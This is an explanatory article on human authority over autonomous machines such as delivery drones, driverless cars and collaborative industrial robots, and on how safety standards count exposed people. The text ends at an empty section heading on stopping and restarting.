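# Human authority over autonomous systems, and how operation changes when people are exposed or come to depend on them

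## What human authority over an autonomous system means

An autonomous system is a machine that, once someone starts it, chooses and carries out its own actions for a while without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, thinly crewed warships and some weapons, though engineers and lawyers disagree about where the category begins. Human authority over such a system is a person's recognised power to authorise, limit, veto, take over or stop what it does, with the duty to answer for it. The subject draws on safety engineering, law and human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It is difficult largely because the same machine, running the same software, can require quite different human authority depending on who is nearby and who has come to rely on it.

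### One drone in three situations

The makers of a hypothetical delivery drone first fly it over an empty, fenced field, where they test new navigation software, load the drone to the limit of what its motors can lift, and cut the power whenever something looks odd. If it crashes there, they lose only the drone.

Next, a company uses the same drone to carry parcels over a town. This creates exposure, the presence of people where the system's actions or failures could harm them. The definition includes actions because a drone can hurt someone while working exactly as intended, for instance by descending into a garden where a child is playing. Cutting the power was the cautious choice over the field, but over the town it is about the worst thing a pilot could do.

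Then a clinic outside the town starts ordering urgent blood by drone. After a year it no longer stocks the rarer types, and the driver who used to bring them has found other work. The clinic's patients are now dependent on the system, which means they would be harmed if it stopped or its service were withdrawn. This dependence grew out of small savings at the clinic without anyone having to decide on it, and the drone company may be the last to find out.

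Exposure and dependence can occur separately. A drone carrying parcels over a town exposes many people who hardly depend on it, while one carrying blood across an uninhabited marsh exposes almost no one but serves a patient who depends on it heavily. The decision to fly is harder when a drone has to carry blood over the town in a rising wind, because grounding it protects the people along the route but endangers the patient.

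An operating mode is a defined state of a system with its own permitted actions, limits and division of control between person and machine. The drone might have a test mode that allows violent manoeuvres while a pilot keeps a thumb on the cut-off switch, and a town mode that allows only fixed corridors at modest speed. People define and select modes, but they may not notice when someone becomes exposed to the system or dependent on it, so the mode can fail to match the situation. If the wind carries the drone over houses while it is still in test mode, it is in the wrong mode even if every part of it works.

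Regulators already treat exposing people to autonomous systems as needing separate permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has granted Zipline, a drone delivery company, exceptions from its ordinary rules. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* with a 2022 number lets one remote pilot operate several small aircraft at once, but it does not list flight over people. An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* with a 2024 number adds flight over people.

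Under a pending U.S. rule, whether a drone or a crewed aircraft must give way would depend partly on how many people are below, and pilots would not decide it case by case. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the rule as a framework for routine drone flight beyond the pilot's line of sight, including package delivery. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the proposal would give drones a presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft, with exceptions that include flight over "Category 5" areas, the most densely populated class. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

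### Five powers that go by one name

If the drone company assures the town that "a human is always in control", it could mean any of five things.

| Power | What it looks like with the drone | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | An official caps the height of all flights | Flights go ahead under whatever limits already stand |
| Authorising | A dispatcher releases each flight | The drone stays on the ground |
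| Vetoing | Software schedules the flight, and the dispatcher has thirty seconds to cancel it | The drone takes off |
| Taking over | A remote pilot steers by hand | The software goes on steering |
| Stopping | A remote pilot orders the drone to land or turn back | The flight continues |

People often confuse authorising with vetoing, since the dispatcher can say no in both cases. They differ in what happens when the dispatcher doesn't respond, as the right-hand column shows. If the dispatcher has fallen asleep, the drone stays grounded when it needs authorisation but launches when the dispatcher only has a veto.

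A person can hold one of these powers without holding the others. The FAA attached 95 conditions to one Zipline approval, including a 400-foot ceiling and a collision and avoidance plan for every location, as FreightWaves reported in *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. Officials who write such conditions shape every flight, but that power does not let them turn a drone in the air. In the invented company, the dispatcher might authorise launches from an office with no radio link to the aircraft. A remote pilot minding ten drones might be able to send any of them home with a button but not steer one by hand, so she can stop a drone but cannot take it over. The doctor at the clinic can ask for a flight, but the man walking his dog under the route cannot. The people with the most to lose from the drone's behaviour may well hold none of the five powers.

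A drone in flight also cannot simply shut off, as it could on a workbench. It has to reach a safe state, one it can enter and stay in without unacceptable risk to anyone. If the drone is carrying blood to a clinic, that includes risk to the patient. Landing early in a meadow may be safe for people in the town but leave the patient without blood. Some systems therefore need fail-operational design, which keeps an essential function running after a failure.

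### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements by the human's place in relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. One drone flight could pass through all three in twenty minutes if a dispatcher approves the launch, a pilot watches the cruise, and the radio link then drops when the drone flies behind a hill.

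The "loop" shorthand doesn't account for limits that people set beforehand. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) imagine a weapon for which people first frame the selection of targets but cannot then override the machine's choice. They class it as out of the loop, which fits the usual definition, even though people had a real say in what it would attack.

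Writers also use the terms inconsistently. Within one article, Firlej and Taeihagh use "in the loop" first for a machine that delivers force only on a human command, and later for constant physical control, as when a driver drives a car. Human factors researchers use "out of the loop" differently, for a person who has lost track of what the machine is doing, as in the "out-of-the-loop performance problems" discussed in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). A pilot who is "on the loop" according to the company's manual can therefore be "out of the loop" in this sense.

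### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, contains the best-known attempt to grade these arrangements. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

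The most commonly cited version is a condensed list of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. It offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The sleeping dispatcher's silence would therefore prevent the action at level 5 but allow it at level 6. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for the human. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

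Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, compared the condensed list with the original three-page table and found that the list omitted a good deal. The original table's title, for example, limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". At level 6, the 1978 wording has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list allows only "a restricted time to veto". Johnson and colleagues also note that the original wording implies that the human can stop the action, but the table contains no stop function.

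The scale's restriction to one step matters most for the study of authority. A blood delivery has many steps, and the drone may be at level 5 for the launch and level 10 for a swerve around a bird. A programmer decided long before the swerve how far the drone may stray from its corridor. The scale does not record when someone made a decision, so it does not distinguish a choice made in an office last year from one the machine makes on the spot. It also does not record who is accountable for the result. It includes only a human and a computer, leaving out the drone company, the manufacturer and the regulator.

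The order of the levels is also questionable. Johnson and colleagues point out that a computer that only "gets" the options may have more power than one that selects among them, if it filters what the human sees. For example, a dispatcher who is shown only two routes, both over the school, can choose freely between them but can't choose to avoid the school.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such frameworks help people design or run highly automated systems. Sheridan answers such criticism in his book by saying that the 1978 paper was never meant to guide design. Both views can be right, because the scale is still useful for describing a single step but describes poorly who governs a whole operation.

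### Authority, ability and responsibility

A person's authority over an autonomous system is what she is permitted to do with it, which can differ from what she is able to do with the skill, information, tools and time she has. Suppose a pilot is supervising ten drones, and an alarm warns her of a crane 100 metres ahead of one that is flying at 25 metres per second. She has four seconds to work out which drone is in trouble, understand the situation and choose a way round. The company's manual entitles her to take over, but she will almost certainly fail to do so in time. Conversely, a mechanic who knows the service password could bring down the whole fleet without having any authority to do so.

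Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, argue that the gap between entitlement and ability results from how automation fails. It tends to fail quickly, in complicated situations that its designers could not cover, so it hands control to a person when that person is least able to use it. The operator may have had no part in the task until then and may be out of practice. They base this argument on engineering experience and established human factors theory, without new measurements, but the case of the pilot with four seconds fits the mechanism they describe. Firlej and Taeihagh raise the same difficulty with a second imagined weapon, whose operator holds a veto but has very little time to use it. They ask whether a human controls that weapon at all, and leave the question open.

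Ability also depends on what the person can see. In an application to the FAA, the delivery company UPS Flight Forward proposed that its remote pilot use an electronic display to track nearby air traffic, and claimed that this was at least as safe as using a human observer. Under this arrangement, the pilot could use their authority to avoid a collision only if the display showed the other aircraft.

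Responsibility, the third term, means answering for the outcome. Whoever holds authority must answer for its use, but an organisation can also make someone answer for events she had no power to change. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automation as creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A sensible rule is that nobody should answer for more than they had authority over, or hold authority they lack the ability to exercise. The case of the pilot blamed for the crane fails this test twice, because she lacked the ability to exercise all her authority and the company made her answer for what she could not do. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, brings the same terms into theories of when human control is good enough to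 count as meaningful.

### Direct and indirect control

People control the drone mostly in ways other than piloting it. Firlej and Taeihagh, who compared US policy on autonomous weapons and driverless vehicles between 2012 and 2018, separate direct control from indirect control. A person exercises direct control by intervening, on site or remotely, while the system operates. Indirect control, which they also call control by design, comes from what people do in advance. They include the testing that makes a system predictable enough for its operators to exercise judgement, and any ethical rules for unavoidable crashes, though they found such rules barely developed. Certification by a regulator is also indirect control, as are the operator's written procedures, such as a rule against launching drones in winds above a certain speed.

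People tend to control an autonomous system less directly when it operates far from them. Zipline says that in some countries its drones fly round trips of more than 140 miles beyond the sight of any observer. No observer can warn of a hazard during such a flight, and the drone may avoid a school because an engineer marked a boundary on a map beforehand.

That line works equally well on every flight. But suppose the engineer also marked a vacant lot as an emergency landing site, and the town has since built a playground on it. The drone will still land there in an emergency. The engineer may have left the company, and a pilot who knows about the playground may have four seconds to act and no way to steer. Direct control would not be enough by itself, because a pilot can override only what the designer has made overridable. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that rule-makers have to consider both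 kinds of control, with different requirements for each.

The playground case leaves two questions open about the drone and similar systems. How should a system's operation change when people become exposed to it or come to depend on it? What must a human then be able to decide, either during operation or beforehand?

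## How engineers count the people exposed

A company that moves its delivery drone from an empty field to a town needs to know how much safer the drone must be. Engineers work this out by expressing the presence of people as a number or a class, which determines how reliable a safeguard must be. A safeguard might be a light beam that stops a factory press when a hand crosses it, or a parachute that opens when a drone's motors fail. Industries count people in different ways, and the main safety standard for cars uses "exposure" to mean something other than the presence of people.

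### Risk graphs in plants and factories

Refineries and chemical plants often use a risk graph, a branching diagram that leads from a few judgements about a hazard to a required level of reliability. *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* traces the method to a German publication, DIN V 19250. The method now appears as an example in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *What is a risk graph?* (Iddir, 2014) lists the four judgements: the consequence of the accident, how often people are exposed to it, their chance of avoiding it, and how likely it is to happen.

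Suppose a tank could burst if its pressure control fails, and an engineer has to specify an automatic shut-off valve. She judges whether a burst would injure someone, kill one person or kill many. She then judges whether people are near the tank rarely or often, and whether they would have enough warning to get away. Finally, she estimates how often the pressure would become dangerous without the valve.

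An engineer who follows a risk graph arrives at a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* (2014) defines the levels for safeguards that act only when something goes wrong, such as a valve. At SIL 1, the valve may fail between one in ten and one in 100 of the times the plant needs it. Each higher level cuts that rate tenfold, so at SIL 4 the valve may fail between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 times.

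In the graph that the equipment maker ABB reproduces, a path that ends at SIL 3 for a likely event ends at SIL 1 for a very unlikely one. Judging that people are present frequently rather than rarely usually raises the result by one level, which means a valve about ten times as reliable. The number of people is counted separately, as part of the consequence, so a hundred visitors once a year raise the rating through consequence, while one worker who is there all day raises it through presence.

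The example graph in IEC 61508 is only an illustration. Omron's *What Factors Should I Take Into Account* warns that the graph's figures may not give adequate safety in a particular application. It says engineers must calibrate the graph, which means checking that the results leave a tolerable risk. Two companies could calibrate it differently and specify different valves for identical tanks.

ISO 13849-1 provides a simpler graph for machinery, a category that BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes as running from small kitchen machines to industrial presses. Engineers judge how severe the injury would be, how often or how long someone is exposed, and whether that person could avoid it. The answer is a required performance level from a to e, which they settle before designing the safeguard, as the six steps in Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* make clear. For a serious injury, the graph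 gives these levels:

| | The person could get clear | The person could hardly get clear |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed rarely or briefly | c | d |
| Exposed often or for long periods | d | e |

Some presses could crush a hand too fast for anyone to pull it back. If a fitter reaches into such a press only once a week, the light beam that stops it needs level d, which means the probability that the safeguard fails dangerously must be below one in a million per hour. If the factory then switches to a product that an operator must load by hand every two minutes, the same press needs level e, with a probability below one in ten million per hour, because someone reaches in more often.

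### Cars and the missing driver

For road vehicles, engineers use ISO 26262, which covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach (2018) explains its three ratings in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

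If none of the three is zero, engineers add them up. A total of 10 requires automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest. A total of 9 requires C, 8 requires B and 7 requires A. A lower total requires only ordinary good engineering practice.

Exposure here means how often a driving situation occurs, such as braking in town or overtaking on a wet road. Driving through town counts as very frequent whether the pavements are empty or full of schoolchildren. The severity scale doesn't count people either. It stops at fatal injuries, so a fault that could kill thirty people scores no higher than one that could kill one. The exposure classes suit a brake maker, who cannot know which street a car will be on, but they don't measure how many people could be harmed.

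Controllability is harder to apply to a driverless car. It rates whether an average driver could prevent the harm, so every rating below C3 gives the vehicle credit for having a driver. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that removing the driver removes that credit, including for faults in parts unrelated to automation.

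Suppose a car loses the power assistance for its brakes in town traffic. A crash could kill someone (S3), and town driving is very frequent (E4). If nearly every driver could still stop by pressing the pedal hard, engineers might choose C1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. If the same car on the same street had no driver and no automated substitute for that hard press, the rating would rise to C3 and the total to 10, or ASIL D.

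The designers of an automated driving kit may not know which failures the original carmaker relied on the driver to handle. Koopman and colleagues list some they have noticed or experienced, including a tyre blowout that the driver steers through and a headlight failure at speed, after which the driver stops the car by starlight. They advise designers to obtain or reverse-engineer the carmaker's assumptions, then show that the automation can do what the driver would have done. Where the assumptions are unavailable, they recommend a fresh analysis of possible faults and a search through defects reported in comparable production cars.

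One response is to give credit for a machine that reacts well. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how reliably a vehicle can hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. The paper, written partly by engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, compares the backup claimed in the design with what tests show is achievable in a given place. For example, a truck may be designed to pull onto the shoulder after a fault, but parked cars may force it to stop in its lane. The company would then have to qualify that claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads.

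Shinde and colleagues also propose rating how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate the vehicle's movements. This would add people outside the car to an assessment that used to depend on the person inside. They offer both measures as supplements for standards bodies to consider, so a manufacturer can't yet claim credit for a backup under ISO 26262. To earn credit, the backup would also have to be independent enough of the main system that the two wouldn't fail together.

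### Expected casualties

Engineers who assess falling rockets and aircraft count people more directly. They estimate expected casualties, the average number of people a flight would kill or seriously injure if it took place many times:

E = Σ (pᵢ × Aᵢ × Dᵢ)

For each type of failure i, pᵢ is its probability, Aᵢ is the casualty area (the area within which debris would kill or seriously injure a person), and Dᵢ is the population density where the debris lands. The sum is over all types of failure.

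Suppose a hypothetical spacecraft returning to Earth has a 0.001 probability of losing control and a casualty area of 20 m², or 0.00002 km². Over farmland with 10 people per km², a crash would hit 0.0002 people on average. Multiplying by the failure probability gives 2 × 10⁻⁷ expected casualties per flight, or one in five million flights. Over a city with 6,000 people per km², the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 8,300 flights.

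In a second type of failure, the craft breaks up and scatters fragments over a casualty area of 500 m². Even at a tenth of the first failure's probability, it contributes more to the total.

| Type of failure | 10 people per km² | 6,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (0.001, 20 m²) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Break-up (0.0001, 500 m²) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

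Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets limits for such flights (eCFR, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, text as of August 2026). Collective risk, the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole, may not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch or reentry. The invented craft is well within this limit over farmland, but over the city the risk from loss of control alone exceeds it by a fifth. The limit for people working at neighbouring launch operations is twice as high.

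A separate limit caps each member of the public's probability of becoming a casualty at 1 × 10⁻⁶. If a loss of control is equally likely to bring the craft down anywhere in a 10 km² part of the city, each resident's risk is only 2 × 10⁻⁹, far below the individual limit, even though the collective risk is too high. A flight can also pass the collective test but break the individual limit. If a lighthouse keeper lives alone in a landing zone 100 metres square, and every loss of control ends somewhere in that square, her risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is twice the individual limit, but the flight easily passes the collective test because only one person is below.

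A flight within both limits still needs human approval. Under the same regulations, the operator must appoint a mission director with authority to give the final go-ahead, and a safety official with direct access to the director. The director must make sure all the official's concerns are addressed.

Operators must also guard against accidents that are unlikely but catastrophic. One way is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if the failure happens, however unlikely it is. With a casualty area of 20 m², the invented craft reaches this limit at 50 people per km², and over the city its conditional expected casualties are 0.12. Above 0.01, an operator who relies on aborting the flight needs an abort system that meets the stricter of two sets of requirements.

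Industry dislikes this test. In its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee objects that even a very reliable reentry vehicle fails the test just by flying over people. Deliberately breaking up the vehicle would scatter debris and could increase the danger. The committee wants the FAA to replace the test's figure with a requirement that the risk of such events be "extremely remote".

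Their point about reliability is arithmetically correct, but a limit that ignores failure probability also protects people when the estimate of that probability is wrong. The committee itself says that the FAA has licensed only 54 reentries, far too few to demonstrate the reliability the FAA accepts as an alternative, which corresponds to 87,000 flights without a failure. A newly designed vehicle will have even less history on which to base an estimate.

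The committee also asked the FAA to consider raising the basic limits, which the committee says come from values that federal launch ranges adopted more than fifteen years ago. Operators now have to count the risk to ships far from the launch site under the same limits. In July 2026 the FAA was setting up another committee to recommend changes to these rules (Smith, 2026, *FAA Forming Committee to Weigh on Part 450 Licensing Rule Update*). People still have to decide how many casualties are acceptable, because the formula can only estimate how many a flight would cause.

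### Classes of ground beneath a drone

Aviation authorities sort drone flights into classes, and most operators don't calculate expected casualties for each flight. The European method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes closest to the formula for expected casualties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses it for flights that are too risky for its simplest category but don't need the full certification of a crewed aircraft. EASA adopted version 2.5 of SORA in 2025.

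Under that version, an operator finds the drone's ground risk class from its size, its speed and the highest population density beneath it. For a drone up to three metres across and no faster than 35 metres per second, the classes are:

| People below | Ground risk class |
|---|---|
| Controlled area with no uninvolved people | 1 |
| Fewer than 5 per km² | 3 |
| Fewer than 50 per km² | 4 |
| Fewer than 500 per km² | 5 |
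| Fewer than 5,000 per km² | 6 |
| Fewer than 50,000 per km² | 7 |

The farmland in the earlier example would be class 4 and the city class 7. Each class covers about a tenfold increase in density, so a 600-fold difference in people becomes a difference of three classes. The operator can lower the class by showing that most people will be under shelter, or by fitting a parachute that softens the impact. The method doesn't cover flights that remain above class 7. For other flights, the operator combines the ground class with the risk of hitting other aircraft, and the result determines how much evidence the authority will require about the drone's design, its maintenance and the crew's training.

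The United States sorts drones flying over people mostly by the injury they could cause. Its Part 107 rules for small drones date from 2016, and a 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. The amendment created four categories. The lightest drones, up to 250 grams, qualify if they have no exposed blades that could cut skin. Heavier drones must either stay within limits on impact injury or hold an airworthiness certificate. Among drones subject to the injury limits, those that hit harder face tighter restrictions near crowds. A drone can therefore qualify to fly over people without its operator counting them.

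In August 2026 most commercial operators still needed an individual waiver to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The pending rule on right of way, Part 108, would replace these waivers with a standing framework based partly on population density. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that drones would have to stay below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites. On 3 December 2026, AVweb reported that the final rule was still under federal review.

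### Rare crowds and repeated flights

All these methods depend on an estimate of who is present, and an annual average can hide a short-lived crowd. For example, a square kilometre of pasture that is empty all year except for a two-day festival with 5,000 people has an average density of 27 people per km². For the 0.001 failure with a casualty area of 20 m², that gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ expected casualties. On a festival day the figure is 1 × 10⁻⁴, more than 180 times as high. Operators can avoid this error by using the highest density at the hour of the flight, but only if they know about the festival.

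In a factory too, a low exposure rating makes sense only if a person's visits have nothing to do with the fault. An engineer may rate exposure to a tank as rare because a technician visits it for only ten minutes a week. But if she goes there whenever the pressure gauge looks wrong, she is most likely to be beside the tank when it is about to burst.

Even an accurate expected value can be the same for very different accidents. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a hundred both have an expected value of 1 × 10⁻⁴, but their conditional expected casualties are 1 and 100. That is a good reason to keep some measure of this kind, even if the present US limit proves unworkable for reentry.

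Limits per flight also don't account for how often a vehicle flies. The launch limits don't apply to delivery drones, but suppose a drone with the farmland figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷ makes 10,000 deliveries a year. It would cause an average of 0.002 casualties a year. At the city figure it would cause 1.2, which towns would be unlikely to accept. The FAA suggested to its Aerospace Rulemaking Committee an annual risk budget for the whole launch industry, combined with limits for each mission based on the vehicle's capabilities. Some members were interested, but the committee did not reach unanimous agreement on any approach.

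A total can also hide who bears the risk. A fleet of driverless cars might halve deaths overall while killing more wheelchair users than human drivers did. Koopman and Widen argue against judging such vehicles by a single net figure. They would require lower risk than human driving under comparable conditions, limits on shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, more detailed attention to risk, and separate consideration of fairness. These requirements make approval harder to reduce to one test, but they would catch harms that the fleet's average hides.

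### Changes of use

Engineers choose a class based on what they expect at the time. If workers on a guarded production line start reaching in every few minutes to clear jams, the line needs a level e safeguard but still has the level d one originally specified. Koopman and colleagues note that new patterns of use might similarly alter a driverless car's severity and exposure ratings, as well as its controllability rating. A car that once spent most nights in a garage might spend them outside bars if it becomes a taxi.

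The obvious remedy is to keep the analysis up to date. US launch operators that rely on a flight hazard analysis are legally required to update it continually throughout the system's life. The regulations, published in the eCFR, also require all launch operators to have a process for comparing flight data with their earlier assumptions and resolving any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. For machinery, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a more detailed written specification of each safety function. *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, lists the triggering event, the intended reaction and the required performance level among the contents. A later engineer can at least check this specification against what the workers now do.

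These duties work best where operators collect data after every run, as launch companies do. A factory may not learn that its workers have been reaching past a guard until one of them loses a finger. A later section discusses the further questions of authority that arise when people arrive after a decision has been fixed.

### Harms without an agreed unit

The methods for counting exposure mostly cover bodily harm. Schildbach explains that ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and leaves out damage to property. If a drone passed a woman's bedroom window forty times a day with its camera running, she could have almost no chance of physical injury but a serious loss of privacy, and none of the ratings described here would include that loss.

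Some standards also cover losses other than injury. The process-industry guide IEC 61511-3 includes risk graphs for environmental damage and the loss of assets, according to the contents page from IEC (2016). The US launch rules limit the probability of disabling "critical assets", including things that federal agencies depend on. Engineers can describe these losses fairly clearly, such as a polluted river or a satellite that stops working, but they have no comparable agreed measure for fear, humiliation or being watched.

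Engineers could defend the narrower count on practical grounds. A casualty is reasonably easy to define, so a regulator can compare two designs and check a company's arithmetic. If the company could include privacy in the same total, it might offset a real danger to life with a generous estimate of some other benefit. A separate rule on where the camera may point would protect the woman at the window better, and it would apply however small her chance of being hit.

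## What changes when a person comes within reach

A risk class specifies how reliable a safeguard must be, but engineers still have to decide what the machine should do when someone walks up to it. They have worked this out in most detail for industrial robots, which are mostly jointed arms that weld, paint or lift parts. Traditionally, a fence surrounded the robot, and opening the gate stopped it. Many manufacturers now want people and robots to work at the same bench, so the robot has to operate differently as people come and go.

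The main international standard for these machines is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool on the arm and the surrounding space. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for robots that work alongside people. ANSI, the American standards body, lists requirements for operating modes among the 2025 additions.

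### Four ways to share a workspace

Suppose a worker and a robot assemble pumps at the same bench. Engineers have four methods for protecting her.

With monitored standstill, the robot stops when a person enters its space and holds its position with the motors still powered. If the arm then moves, the safety controls trigger something close to an emergency stop. Keeping the motors powered lets work resume sooner and reduces wear, according to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US workplace safety agency that predates the 2025 standard.

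In hand guiding, a worker steers the robot arm herself. In OSHA's example, she guides a robot as it lifts a heavy box onto a truck. The robot carries the weight but moves only while she directs it and keeps a control pressed.

With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close a person is to the robot. The robot slows as the person approaches and stops before they can touch it. The sensors can also be built into the work area, as in the external observer systems that Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*.

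With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while it is moving, provided the contact is too gentle to injure them. Engineers can choose an arm too weak and slow to hurt anyone, or fit a stronger one with joint sensors that slow or stop it. They then measure the force and pressure of each contact they expect and compare the results with limits for the part of the body touched. The limits are meant to prevent pain as well as injury. Separate limits apply to a knock on a hand that can move away and a squeeze that traps the hand against the bench. Engineers have to keep the robot away from the person's face, temples and throat.

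Engineers often combine the last two methods, so that the robot works fast while nobody is near and, when someone comes back, slows to a speed at which contact is harmless.

Manufacturing Dive counts four methods in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), while IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration and leaves out the standstill. The difference is mostly in labels, because OSHA already told employers never to use the standstill alone. The 2025 edition lists it as a control function, alongside speed limits and restart interlocks.

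None of these methods makes a robot safe in every use. Manufacturing Dive stresses that safety depends on the whole installation, so a factory can't buy a "collaborative" arm and assume people may work beside it. An arm that could harmlessly bump a worker's shoulder becomes dangerous when fitted with a knife. The methods also assume trained workers. ISO (2025) singles out places open to the public in describing the standard's scope, so the owner of a café with a robot barista shouldn't assume these methods are enough.

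### The separation distance

For speed and separation monitoring, engineers need to know how close the worker can come before the robot must begin to stop. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

Sp(t₀) = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance at the present moment, t₀. The controls can recalculate it as the person and the robot move. Sh is how far the person travels while the system reacts and the robot stops. Sr is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing area before the sensor registers it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

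Suppose the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards her at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. If the robot brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. The three allowances total 0.15 m. The last column repeats the calculation for a robot moving at 0.25 m/s that stops in 0.1 seconds.

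| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sh, the person's approach | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Sr, the robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Ss, the robot while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125 m |
| C + Zd + Zr, the allowances | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 1.04 m | about 0.51 m |

In both cases the worker's walking accounts for more than half the distance. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it then stops sooner, so she has less time to walk into it. If the slow robot still took 0.3 seconds to stop, the distance would fall only to about 0.85 m. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* therefore argues that robot manufacturers should measure and publish better stopping data.

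The calculated distance depends on the engineer's assumptions. If someone later fits a heavier gripper and the fast robot takes 0.4 seconds to stop, the distance should rise from 1.04 m to 1.25 m. If instead the worker runs at 3 m/s, it should be 1.60 m. Engineers take approach speeds from another standard, ISO 13855, whose 2024 edition also covers distances that change during operation, according to Drives and Controls. OSHA tells employers to keep testing the robot's stopping performance and safety distances after installation. Employers can also compare checksums, short codes that a computer derives from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection.

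### Working inside the fence

Some jobs require a person to stand next to a robot while it moves. A technician teaching the robot a new path may need to watch the tool from a few centimetres away. She switches the robot to manual reduced-speed mode and moves it with a teach pendant, a portable control unit. In this mode no part of the robot may exceed 250 mm/s, and OSHA adds that the robot should move slowly enough for her to avoid being hit. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, notes that the 2025 edition separates this fixed limit from "monitored speed", which the safety system supervises.

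The pendant usually has a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if she lets go or squeezes harder. The switch works this way because a frightened person may drop the pendant or clench her hand around it. After a hard squeeze, she has to release the switch completely before she can enable motion again.

An enabling switch is a strong form of authorisation because the technician has to keep authorising the robot for as long as it moves. If she faints, the robot stops. A drone flight, by contrast, goes ahead once a dispatcher has released it, even if he then falls asleep.

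She also needs to know that nobody else can start the robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* reports that the 2025 edition sets conditions for controlling a robot over a network and rules on the priority of local control. OSHA describes a related principle, a single point of control, which means that when a person controls the robot from one place, nobody can override them from another. Without it, a colleague at a desk could move the arm while her hand was inside the gripper.

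OSHA warns that some safeguards that work in automatic mode may be inactive in manual mode. It also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance, outside normal operation. People can therefore be most exposed during a test period, which a manager might think of as the time before the robot enters service.

### Stopping and restarting

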